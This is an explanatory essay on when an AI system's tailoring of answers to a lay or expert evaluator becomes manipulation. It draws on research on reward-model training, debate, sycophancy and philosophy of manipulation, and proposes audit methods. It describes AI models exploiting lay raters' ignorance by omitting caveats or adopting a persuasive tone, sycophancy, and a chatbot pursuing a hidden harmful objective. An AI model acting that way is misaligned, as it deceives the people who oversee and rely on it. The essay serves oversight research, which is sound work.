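# When AI systems tailor arguments to an evaluator's expertise: communication or manipulation

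## What it means to tailor an argument to an evaluator

Tailoring is any change an AI system makes to its output based on information it has or infers about the reader. For example, an assistant can word the same answer differently for readers who know more or less about the subject. Some readers are evaluators, or judges, who decide whether an output is right or good. Developers use their decisions to train and check AI systems. Tailoring can help an evaluator understand an answer, but it can also lead them to approve a bad one.

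Suppose an assistant is asked twice whether someone on lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, can also take ibuprofen. A rater with no medical training grades one answer, and a pharmacist grades the other. The assistant has some hint of who is reading, perhaps from the wording of the question.

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that relaxes the blood vessels. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). The pharmacist can check an answer against a US prescribing label such as RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026). According to the label, taking the two together may damage the kidneys of patients who are elderly, who are "volume-depleted" (short of body fluid, including people on diuretics, or water tablets), or whose kidneys already work poorly. The damage is usually reversible, but sometimes includes acute kidney failure. RemedyRepack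 also advises periodic kidney tests for anyone on both drugs, and adds that NSAIDs may weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure.

### Five ways the two answers could differ

The obvious difference is vocabulary, but even a change of wording can lose content. The lisinopril label uses "volume-depleted", while the consumer drug guide Worst Pills, Best Pills uses "dehydrated" and adds in brackets that diuretics can be the cause. The note matters because doctors may add a diuretic when lisinopril alone does not control a patient's blood pressure. Without the note, a patient on water tablets who drinks plenty could read "dehydrated" and conclude that the warning does not apply to them.

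The answers could also contain different facts. *Lisinopril*, a patient page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists ibuprofen among medicines that may not mix well with the drug but gives no reason. An older NHS page, *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, tells patients to let their doctor know if they take ibuprofen and reassures them that low-dose aspirin is safe. An omission matters more when the missing claim is material, meaning that its presence, absence or truth could change a reasonable reader's decision. For a 75-year-old on a diuretic, the kidney warning is material, unlike the name of the enzyme that lisinopril blocks.

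A writer can state the same facts with more or less confidence. RemedyRepack says the combination "may result in" worse kidney function in certain patients. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?*, which covers another ACE inhibitor, says more bluntly that taking the two together "significantly increases the risk of sudden kidney failure". Someone who read only the second would come away more worried than someone who read only the first.

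An assistant can also tailor the verdict, meaning the final answer or recommendation apart from the reasons for it. Patient.info advises people on ramipril to avoid regular ibuprofen, prefer paracetamol, and, if they must take ibuprofen, take the lowest dose for the shortest time and speak to their doctor. RemedyRepack does not forbid the lisinopril combination, and its advice about kidney tests assumes that some patients will take both. An assistant that trims these qualifications could draw a plain "no" or a plain "yes" from much the same evidence, and give one to the lay rater and the other to the pharmacist.

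Care is the hardest difference to see because it may leave no trace in the text. The system may have written one answer after checking the current label and asking the user about age, kidney disease and other tablets, while the other may be just the first plausible paragraph it generated. The pharmacist would probably notice that nobody had asked about diuretics, but the lay rater might find the two answers equally good.

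Human authors wrote these medical pages for different audiences, and nobody would accuse the NHS of deceiving patients by leaving out the enzyme. Lay and expert versions ordinarily differ. Whether a particular difference is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and on more than the wording.

### Why the grader's knowledge matters

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. Sometimes another AI system supplies the ratings instead of people. For some tasks, developers can use automatic checks, such as running a program against test cases or comparing a puzzle solution with the known one. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),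 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that training in domains without such checks, such as creative writing and experiment design, still relies substantially on labels from human experts and ratings from models. Advising a patient about ibuprofen looks much more like these tasks than like solving a puzzle with a known solution.

Approval also matters outside training. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human judgement as critical at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use. It lists "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that after release, the overseer is often a single person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.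 In the ibuprofen example, the patient is the overseer.

In each case the system's score depends on the grader's approval, and the truth affects the score only as far as the grader can detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that the pharmacist approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the lay rater approves 80% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones that read well. Being correct then raises approval by 70 percentage points with the pharmacist and 5 with the lay rater. If a reassuring tone adds 10 points with the lay rater whether or not the answer is correct, it raises that rater's approval twice as much as being correct does.

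Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, conclude that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Later experiments have confirmed this worry. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research, where the tasks are hard to supervise and human approval does not indicate correctness. Approving a wrong answer also does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues note that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

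None of this requires a system that sets out to fool anyone. Training strengthens whatever earned approval.

An assistant that cannot tell its graders apart has to give them all much the same answer, so the pharmacist's strictness also protects the lay reader. Once it can tell them apart and tailor its answers, the highest-scoring policy may be to focus on correctness for the pharmacist and on persuasiveness for everyone else. This is an argument about incentives, and experiments are needed to show whether real systems behave this way.

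### Lay and expert judges

An expert judge has the specialist knowledge to check an output unaided, and a lay judge lacks it. This definition follows the roles that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out for their experiments in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their non-experts understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they cannot reliably do the task or oversee a model doing it.

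Expertise in this sense depends on both the person and the question. The pharmacist is an expert on whether ibuprofen and lisinopril mix, but may well be a lay judge of the computer code the same assistant writes an hour later. The patient knows better than any pharmacist how many ibuprofen tablets they take in a week. In the study by Michael and colleagues, experts had read a particular science-fiction story and lay judges had not. The 19 participants served in both roles, so an expert on one story could be a lay judge of the next. Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of knowledge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert cannot reliably verify software because they lack development skill or have limited "cognitive bandwidth".

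Researchers therefore have to test whether someone is a layperson rather than infer it from a job title. Bowman and colleagues hired two groups of five people to answer hard multiple-choice questions. In the group given specialised exam questions, one member got 84% right without help, against 57% for the other four. The researchers excluded that person from the results, along with a similar outlier in the second group, because neither seemed to lack anything the model could supply.

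An AI judge can be weaker or stronger than the system it judges, much as a human evaluator can be a layperson or an expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges and distinguished two kinds of gap. In some of their tasks, the judge has less information because it cannot see an article that the stronger model has read. In others, both models see the same material, but the judge is worse at reasoning about it. Researchers can measure this reasoning gap by having each model attempt the task alone. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles and its judge solved 12.5%.

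A strong judge playing a layperson differs from a weak judge. Researchers often give a model a persona, a short description of a reader or judge, to see how its output changes. A model with the persona of a retired bus driver may still know most of what is in a pharmacology textbook, and may catch errors that a real bus driver would miss. Presentation can also influence strong AI judges. Elasky and colleagues cite known biases towards answers in a certain position, towards longer answers and towards the judge model's own output.

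### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let evaluators supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. A common test of such a method, called sandwiching, uses a task on which the model is more capable than lay people but less capable than experts. The lay people use the method to try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end.

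In debate, two AI systems see a question, state opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a zero-sum game for training. In the ibuprofen case, one debater might argue that a few days of tablets will do no harm. The other would reply that this patient takes a diuretic, and the first would have to answer that or lose. The judge has to assess only the point where the argument ends, not every consideration about the two drugs. The scheme depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

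In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge, who can usually ask it questions, decides whether to accept that answer. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. They regard it as a worst-case version of RLHF because the judge depends on one knowledgeable source, which is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is presumably right about common drugs far more often than that, so consultancy exaggerates how often a user encounters a bad argument, though not necessarily how hard it is to resist one. Kenton and colleagues also use open consultancy, which is closer to the patient's position because the system chooses which answer to defend.

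Debate and consultancy both reward tailoring, because a debater or consultant arguing for the wrong answer succeeds by making the case that its particular judge will find most convincing.

### What a reader knows, believes and wants to hear

An assistant can tailor an answer to what the reader knows, believes or wants to hear. Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether they can take ibuprofen. If they don't know the word "renal", an assistant that writes "kidney" is adapting to what they know. If they mention having read that anything sold without a prescription is safe with their tablets, the assistant can adapt to that belief by correcting it in the first sentence or by quietly building on it. If their back hurts, the ibuprofen is already in the cupboard, and they plainly hope for a yes, an assistant that says yes for that reason is adapting to what they want to hear.

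People easily confuse knowledge with belief, partly because the two often go together. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, distinguished them when recruiting judges for a study of claims about COVID-19, selecting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. As they point out, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still struggle to judge a specific claim about how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

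Most research on the second and third kinds of adaptation calls it sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. In an early paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define it as matching the user's beliefs over giving truthful responses, and trace it partly to the human judgements used in training. Later work has been more careful about when agreement is a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. By their standard, agreeing with a valid claim is fine, and strongly challenging one is a separate fault.

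Bhattacharjee and colleagues also hold that a model should respect genuine preferences. In the ibuprofen case, an assistant that leans towards paracetamol because the patient would rather not have extra blood tests is respecting a preference about what to do. But if it leaves out the kidneys because the patient would rather not think about them, the preference has changed what the assistant says about the facts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, makes a related distinction between accepting a user's factual errors and always taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas.

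Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose the most explicit of these rules in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. A response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, preference, assumption or self-image), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed caveat. The answer does not have to be false, and a friendly tone or a change of style, such as swapping "renal" for "kidney", is not enough.

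The rule also shows what sycophancy leaves out. A lay rater who asks about ibuprofen neutrally, without showing an opinion or a hope for a particular answer, has given no cue, so Li and colleagues' first condition fails. If the assistant then gives a careless or wrong answer that only a pharmacist would catch, the answer is not sycophantic, but it still exploits the rater's ignorance. A system could therefore pass every test for sycophancy and still treat lay judges worse than experts.

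It is seldom possible to tell from a single answer how an assistant has adapted to its reader. If the kidney warning is missing, the assistant may have inferred that the reader already knew about it, thought it was overblown, or did not want to hear it. To tell these apart, researchers need to keep the question the same and change one thing about the reader at a time, starting with a pharmacist and a lay reader who both ask without expressing a view.

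## Deciding what may change with the audience

An assistant tailors its answer when it writes "kidney" for a lay rater and "renal" for a pharmacist, and also when it mentions the kidney risk only to the pharmacist. Most people would welcome the plainer word and object to the missing warning, but many changes fall in between, and judging them requires a clearer idea of what manipulation is. Philosophers disagree about that, and tailoring can go wrong in different ways under their main accounts.

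### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can reflect on and evaluate, and with coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. Someone facing an argument or a threat knows what is going on. In one example, friends of a martini lover who worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know the person will see them. The person decides not to drink that evening, unaware of the plan. The paper calls this manipulation, even though the person would agree that the decision was good. If other friends had openly paraded martinis in front of the person, the person could have weighed that like any other temptation.

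Nobody knows everything that shapes a decision, so influence must be more than unexplained to count as "hidden". Susser and colleagues argue that people rely on assumptions that are usually reliable, and that hidden influence undermines those assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic health warning on a cigarette packet can roughly tell why it is there. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the warning in the hope of turning smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated by the same picture.

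A rater who reads a plainly worded answer likewise assumes that the assistant chose the words to be understood. If it did, the assistant is hiding nothing, even if it never mentions the choice. But the assumption is false if it chose them because untrained raters approve soothing answers. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation becomes more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses. An assistant that can infer a rater's ignorance from how they phrase a question is well placed to target that ignorance.

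Other accounts start from the effect on the person's reasoning. Robert Noggle surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) and finds that the popular phrase "bypassing reason" is a poor definition of manipulation. Taken literally, it fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising but misses guilt trips and exaggeration, whose targets still deliberate. If it means any non-rational influence, then even dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation.

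Accounts on which manipulation corrupts reasoning without switching it off are more useful here. In an early account of this kind, *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. An evaluator can check an answer against each ideal. A false claim about ibuprofen corrupts belief, three sentences on stomach upset that crowd out any mention of the kidneys corrupt attention, and an alarming tone about a small risk corrupts emotion. Noggle's survey also covers accounts based on pressure, such as nagging and emotional blackmail. These matter less for a single written answer, though they would apply to a chatbot that kept urging a doubtful rater to approve.

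Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. A father who tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York may be transparent, and she may cancel the trip anyway. An online marketer nearing 30, who has never planned to have children, sees that advertisers are targeting her with baby products and begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, then whether it took place depends on whether the victim saw through it, and the obvious remedy is to educate victims. In AI oversight, that would make lay raters responsible for seeing through the answers.

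Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. This is manipulation even if good reasons exist and the manipulator knows them, because the manipulator would have used the method regardless. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness but later changed the term to indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

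Training on human approval fits the description of indifference uncomfortably well, because it rewards text that the rater approves of, whether or not the text gave the rater a reason to approve.

### Whether an AI system needs intentions

Most of these accounts mention the manipulator's state of mind. Susser and colleagues require that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden. Klenk's manipulator has an aim, although Klenk allows that software may be a manipulator. Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, describes someone who offers reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. Since people dispute whether AI systems have intentions, a developer could answer any charge of manipulation by saying that no person or machine was trying to mislead the rater.

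Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever one gets people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could easily settle on features that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that the algorithm manipulates no one because it has no intentions. Noggle expects many people to find both conclusions unappealing, and describes some positions in between. Machines might manipulate in a looser sense, or exert an influence that is only "manipulation-like". Klenk's view suggests that a system might manipulate if it operates without regard for people's reasons. Or the fault may lie with designers who took too little care to prevent such influence.

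The human cases are also less clear than they first appear. Noggle cites Marcia Baron's argument that someone can manipulate recklessly, without being aware of it, and Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to inattentive relatives. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, but Joan does not consciously intend it.

The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* describes a useful middle category, influence that is not accidental but need not be intended. Tailoring that comes from training belongs in this category. If a model keeps producing a reassuring sentence because raters approved of it, the sentence is there because of its effect on them, whatever happens inside the model.

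Susser and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because proving manipulation in their sense takes evidence about both the influencer's intentions and the target's decisions. They therefore examine "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Evaluators of AI systems can do the same. Intention may matter for assigning blame, but a developer choosing whether to reward an answer needs to know what it contains and how it affects the people who judge it.

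### Why some tailoring is required

A ban on all tailoring would be simple to enforce but would make answers worse. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Under the maxims he based on this idea, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear.

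What is clear, relevant or sufficient depends on the listener. An assistant that gave the pharmacist and the patient the same paragraph would either confuse the patient or tell the pharmacist nothing new. Grice was describing what makes conversation work, not setting moral rules, but anyone who asks for advice relies on the answer being clear, relevant and sufficient.

The maxims also limit adaptation because they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say more than the evidence supports. The lay rater who wants a yes or no about ibuprofen puts the assistant in that position. The evidence supports "it depends on your kidneys and your other tablets", even if the rater wants a shorter answer.

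Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca (1991), in *The New Rhetoric*, hold that argument is entirely relative to its audience, since it aims to win that audience's agreement. Taken alone, that view would allow any argument that persuades. They therefore distinguish the particular audience in front of the speaker from a "universal audience", an ideal one against which the speaker can measure the argument. An AI system's answer may start from what a lay rater knows, but its reasoning should also withstand scrutiny from people who know more.

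It is less clear who the universal audience is. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) finds that the idea shifts between the agreement of everyone, which no speaker can obtain, and the agreement a speaker deserves, which turns out to be that of a well-read few. An evaluator has to choose actual people to represent this audience. For the ibuprofen question, pharmacists are a sensible choice, provided the evaluator records who they were and does not treat a split panel as settling the question.

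### Where AI evaluators draw the line

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, turns some of this philosophy into a working definition. It defines persuasion as any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

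They also distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which it causes only if it works and the resulting change is bad for the person. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That outcome-based threshold is too high for judging a training signal. A rater may approve a misleading answer about ibuprofen without anyone being hurt that day, but the approval trains the model to write more answers like it.

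The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, beside cyberattacks and criminal content, and places risks to human autonomy in a separate group of systemic risks. When an assistant misleads a rater without anyone telling it to, that looks more like a malfunction than malicious use.

Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. But standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage, and a grader cannot tell from a general rule against manipulation whether a particular caveat may be omitted.

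### Four tests for a tailored answer

The accounts of manipulation and the case for adaptation suggest four questions about any change made for a particular reader. None depends on what the system intended.

1. Missing claims: would an informed reader find a material claim missing or false?
2. Disclosure: could the system say how it adapted the answer without losing the effect?
3. Expert defence: would the system defend the same text before an expert?
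4. Better decisions: does the judge decide better because of the change?

The missing-claims test draws on Noggle's ideals and Grice's maxims. The informed reader knows both the subject and the lay reader's circumstances, and so can tell which omissions matter. Because true statements can mislead, the test has to cover what a reader would reasonably take the answer to imply, as well as whether each sentence is true. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they are low on petrol, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume it is open, so the reply is misleading if the speaker knows the station has closed for the night. Similarly, answering the lisinopril question with "Many people with high blood pressure take ibuprofen" implies that the combination is safe.

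Few people would call a barrister's closing speech manipulation, although it is tailored to the jury and seems to fail this test by leaving out whatever helps the other side. Noggle's survey points to other settings, such as games and drama, where misdirection or playing on emotions may not be wrong at all. In court, the jurors know that the barrister speaks for one party and that an opponent will supply the rest, so what they assume about the speech is true. The missing-claims test should therefore apply to everything the person judging hears. In a debate between two AI systems, that means both sides together. In consultancy, nobody else speaks to supply what the consultant leaves out. A patient who asks an assistant about ibuprofen has no reason to think they are hearing from an advocate.

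The disclosure test comes from the hidden-influence account. If the assistant adds, "I assumed you have no medical training, so I wrote 'kidney' instead of 'renal,'" the reader understands the answer just as well as before. But if it adds, "I left out the kidney warning because readers without medical training prefer reassuring answers," the reader is no longer reassured.

An experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, suggests that a manipulative chatbot's influence can depend heavily on concealment. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appeared, explained how they worked and named the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without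 the disclosures. Part of that drop may reflect general distrust of any chatbot that comes with warnings. A label like that might also make an honest answer less persuasive, so an evaluator should word the disclosure neutrally.

An adaptation can still influence people who know about it, as with the marketer Klenk describes, who knew exactly why she was seeing baby products. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow it even though they distrusted it. Failing the disclosure test is therefore a reason to suspect an adaptation, but passing it doesn't show that the adaptation is acceptable.

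The expert-defence test follows from the universal audience. It also resembles a condition for persuasion in a democracy set by the political theorist Keith Dowding. Noggle reports that, under this condition, persuaders should not appeal to reasons they do not accept themselves. A persuader who uses an argument fit only for people who cannot check it breaks that condition.

Honest simplifications can also seem to break it. A pharmacist who reads "ibuprofen can harm your kidneys if you take it with lisinopril" may object that the danger falls mainly on certain patients and is usually reversible. But the sentence was written for a patient, so the pharmacist should judge it by whether that patient, believing it, would act as they would after reading the full account. A 75-year-old on a diuretic probably would. A healthy 30-year-old might refuse a drug that would have helped them, in which case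 the simplification went too far.

A capable model can produce a fluent defence of almost any text, so evaluators should not rely on a model's defence of its own writing. It is safer to show the lay version to a pharmacist, describe the intended reader, and ask what that reader would get wrong.

The better-decisions test measures discrimination, which is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. If a reassuring tone raises both rates equally, discrimination doesn't change and the judge's decisions are no better.

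Tricks sometimes lead to good decisions, as the friends with their calorie articles showed. An assistant could also use an invented statistic to scare a vulnerable patient away from ibuprofen, which might protect the patient's kidneys. The missing-claims test already rules out the statistic. The better-decisions test would probably rule it out too if the evaluator used many questions and had the assistant argue for wrong answers as well as right ones. Invented statistics can support either, so a judge who is persuaded by them will accept more wrong answers along with the right ones.

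Manipulative tactics in an answer are a poor guide to its effect on people's decisions, although scanning for them would be easier than measuring that effect. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 people talking to chatbots about everyday problems, some with hidden incentives and some without. They found that the results of four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that a model's use of manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. The first three tests can therefore screen an answer before anyone acts on it, but only the fourth measures its effect on judges.

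### What may vary and what may not

The table shows how the tests apply to the changes an evaluator is most likely to meet, assuming the question and the evidence stay the same.

| What changes | Acceptable when | Suspect when | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | The reader would draw the same conclusion from the technical term | The plainer word covers fewer cases | Missing claims |
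| A dropped caveat | The caveat cannot apply to this reader | It might apply, or the system has not found out | Missing claims |
| Technical terms | The reader knows them and they add precision | The reader does not know them and they add only authority | Better decisions |
| Emphasis | The answer leads with what matters most to this reader's choice | It leads with what will please or alarm the reader | Disclosure |
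| The verdict | The reader's circumstances or practical preferences differ | Only the reader's expertise or opinion differs | Expert defence |
| Stated confidence | Only the way of expressing it differs, such as a percentage or a phrase | One reader comes away surer than another | Missing claims |
| Care in preparing the answer | The length of the explanation differs | The amount of checking differs | Expert defence |

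Whether an assistant can leave out a caveat often depends on what it knows about the reader. If it knows it is writing for a healthy 30-year-old who takes only lisinopril, it can omit the warning about diuretics. If it has only guessed this from the reader's casual tone, it has to keep the warning or ask what other tablets the person takes, because the reader may also be taking a diuretic.

Needless jargon shows why one test is not enough. Suppose the assistant tells the lay rater that ibuprofen "may attenuate prostaglandin-dependent renal perfusion", which means roughly that it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. No material claim is missing, and a pharmacist would find nothing to correct. But the phrase would probably stop persuading the rater if the assistant admitted choosing it to sound authoritative. Because the rater can't understand the phrase, it also doesn't help them spot a wrong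 answer written in the same style. For a pharmacist, the same words might be the quickest way to explain the mechanism.

Selective emphasis is harder to judge, because every answer has to put something first. Noggle discusses a surgeon who can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Some defenders of such framing see nothing manipulative in choosing deliberately, since the surgeon has to use one description or at least put one first. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle someone on the way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. An assistant also has to choose what to put first, and it is responsible for that choice. If opening with "usually reversible"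 instead of "acute kidney failure" would change the rater's decision, the answer should give both equal prominence.

A changed verdict is acceptable more often than it may seem, because two people who type the same question may be asking about different patients. A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old who takes a diuretic should perhaps get different advice about ibuprofen. So might two patients with the same risks if one of them would rather avoid extra blood tests. Neither difference depends on how much the reader knows about medicine. To separate the effect of the patient's situation from that of the reader's expertise, an evaluator can have a pharmacist and a layperson ask about the same patient, with the same age, medication and preferences. Any difference that remains in the advice can't be due to the patient.

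## Comparing answers given to lay and expert readers

A pharmacist and a layperson who ask an assistant about the same patient form a matched pair. Evaluators rarely need to recruit either person, because they can give the model a persona for each and compare its answers. Several research groups have done this with medical questions, and their results depend heavily on how they matched the pairs.

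### Building a matched pair

The question has to be worded identically for both readers. "My 75-year-old mother takes lisinopril and a water tablet. Can she take ibuprofen for a week?" works well because either a pharmacist or an office manager could ask it. The evaluator adds one sentence before the question, such as "I'm a pharmacist" or "I'm an office manager with no medical training", and keeps everything else the same, including the model's settings and its access to web search.

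An evaluator can also hold the evidence constant. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares technical and plain-language versions of patients' questions while giving the model the same clinical trial abstracts for both. Because the model has nothing to look up, any difference in its answers comes from how it handles the evidence. But this design can't show whether a model checks less carefully for lay readers. Testing that requires letting the model search freely and logging what it does.

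Models usually generate text partly at random, so even the same pharmacist would get a slightly different answer each time. The evaluator therefore has to ask each version of the question several times. A difference between readers counts only if it is larger than the differences among answers to the same reader. The evaluator should also vary the wording of the persona, in case one phrase has an odd effect of its own. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to a user's age, gender and race, using five variants of each cue and sampling three answers to every prompt.

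Asking the same question with no persona shows which reader's answer changed. Suppose the pharmacist's answer contains six relevant facts and the office manager's contains four. If the answer with no persona contains six, the model left out two for the office manager; if it contains four, the model added two for the pharmacist. Including a persona can also affect the answer regardless of what the persona says. When Weeber and colleagues had models judge who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, adding any kind of persona cue made the models agree less often with the site's users, by up to seven percentage points. Testing a persona unrelated to expertise, such as "I'm a keen gardener", helps separate that general effect from the effect of expertise.

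Finally, the people scoring the answers should not know which reader each one was written for, because expecting condescension may lead them to see it. *ExPerT* (2026), which tests answers written for readers from novice to expert, instructs the model never to mention the user's expertise. That suits a study of which answers people prefer, but in an audit the instruction could change the behaviour under study. It is safer to leave the instruction out and remove phrases such as "as a pharmacist, you'll know" before scoring. Vocabulary will still reveal the intended reader of some answers. One remedy is for one person to list each answer's claims in plain words and for another to score the lists.

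### Credentials, writing style and real histories

A stated credential is the easiest signal to control, but it may exaggerate how much a model tailors its answers in ordinary use. Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of conveying a trait across 24 combinations of task and trait. When users stated the trait in their own message, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. When the model was given only an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, answers differed significantly in 9. One explanation they offer is that the model treats an explicit mention as a request for a personalised answer.

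A reader's stated role also conveys more than expertise. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), adding a patient's context to a health question reduced the knowledge content of answers by an average of 15% and increased emotional and practical support by the same proportion. Practitioners got about as much knowledge as people who stated no role. But "patient" suggests illness and worry as well as a lack of training, and the model may have been responding to any of these.

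Writing style is a more natural signal, since every user has one. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open-weight models to 5,000 of the translations. They rated several aspects of fluency on a four-point scale. A one-point improvement in one aspect was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

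Style affects how well the model understands the request and what it infers about the writer. Human checkers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some of the clumsier prompts may have been harder to follow. Fluency is also a poor proxy for expertise, because a pharmacist trained in Shanghai may not write fluent English. Zhou and colleagues tested only writing tasks, such as drafting a message or a story, where quality depends partly on style.

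Lay and expert users ask different questions, which makes their real histories hard to compare, even though those histories seem the most realistic signal of expertise. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes patients' questions as often short, open-ended and missing important clinical context, while medical exam questions supply everything needed for a single right answer. An auditor who compared answers to real patients with answers to real doctors would mostly be measuring the difference in their questions.

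The auditor can avoid this by placing someone's earlier conversation before a fixed question, but the topic of that conversation then becomes a confound. A pharmacist's conversation probably contains many drug names, which might steer the model towards pharmacology even if it inferred nothing about the user. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues reduced this problem in one of their datasets by matching conversations that opened with similar requests (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026).

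Tonneau and colleagues also found that the choice of signal can matter more than the group it represents. Across 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law, the same type of signal changed answers for Black and white users in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98. Different signals for the same group produced less similar changes, with a correlation of about 0.66. The study covered race and gender, so these figures may not carry over to expertise. Still, a gap between lay and expert answers that appears with a credential, a writing style and a history is much stronger evidence of tailoring to expertise than one that appears with a credential alone.

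### How models estimate what a reader knows

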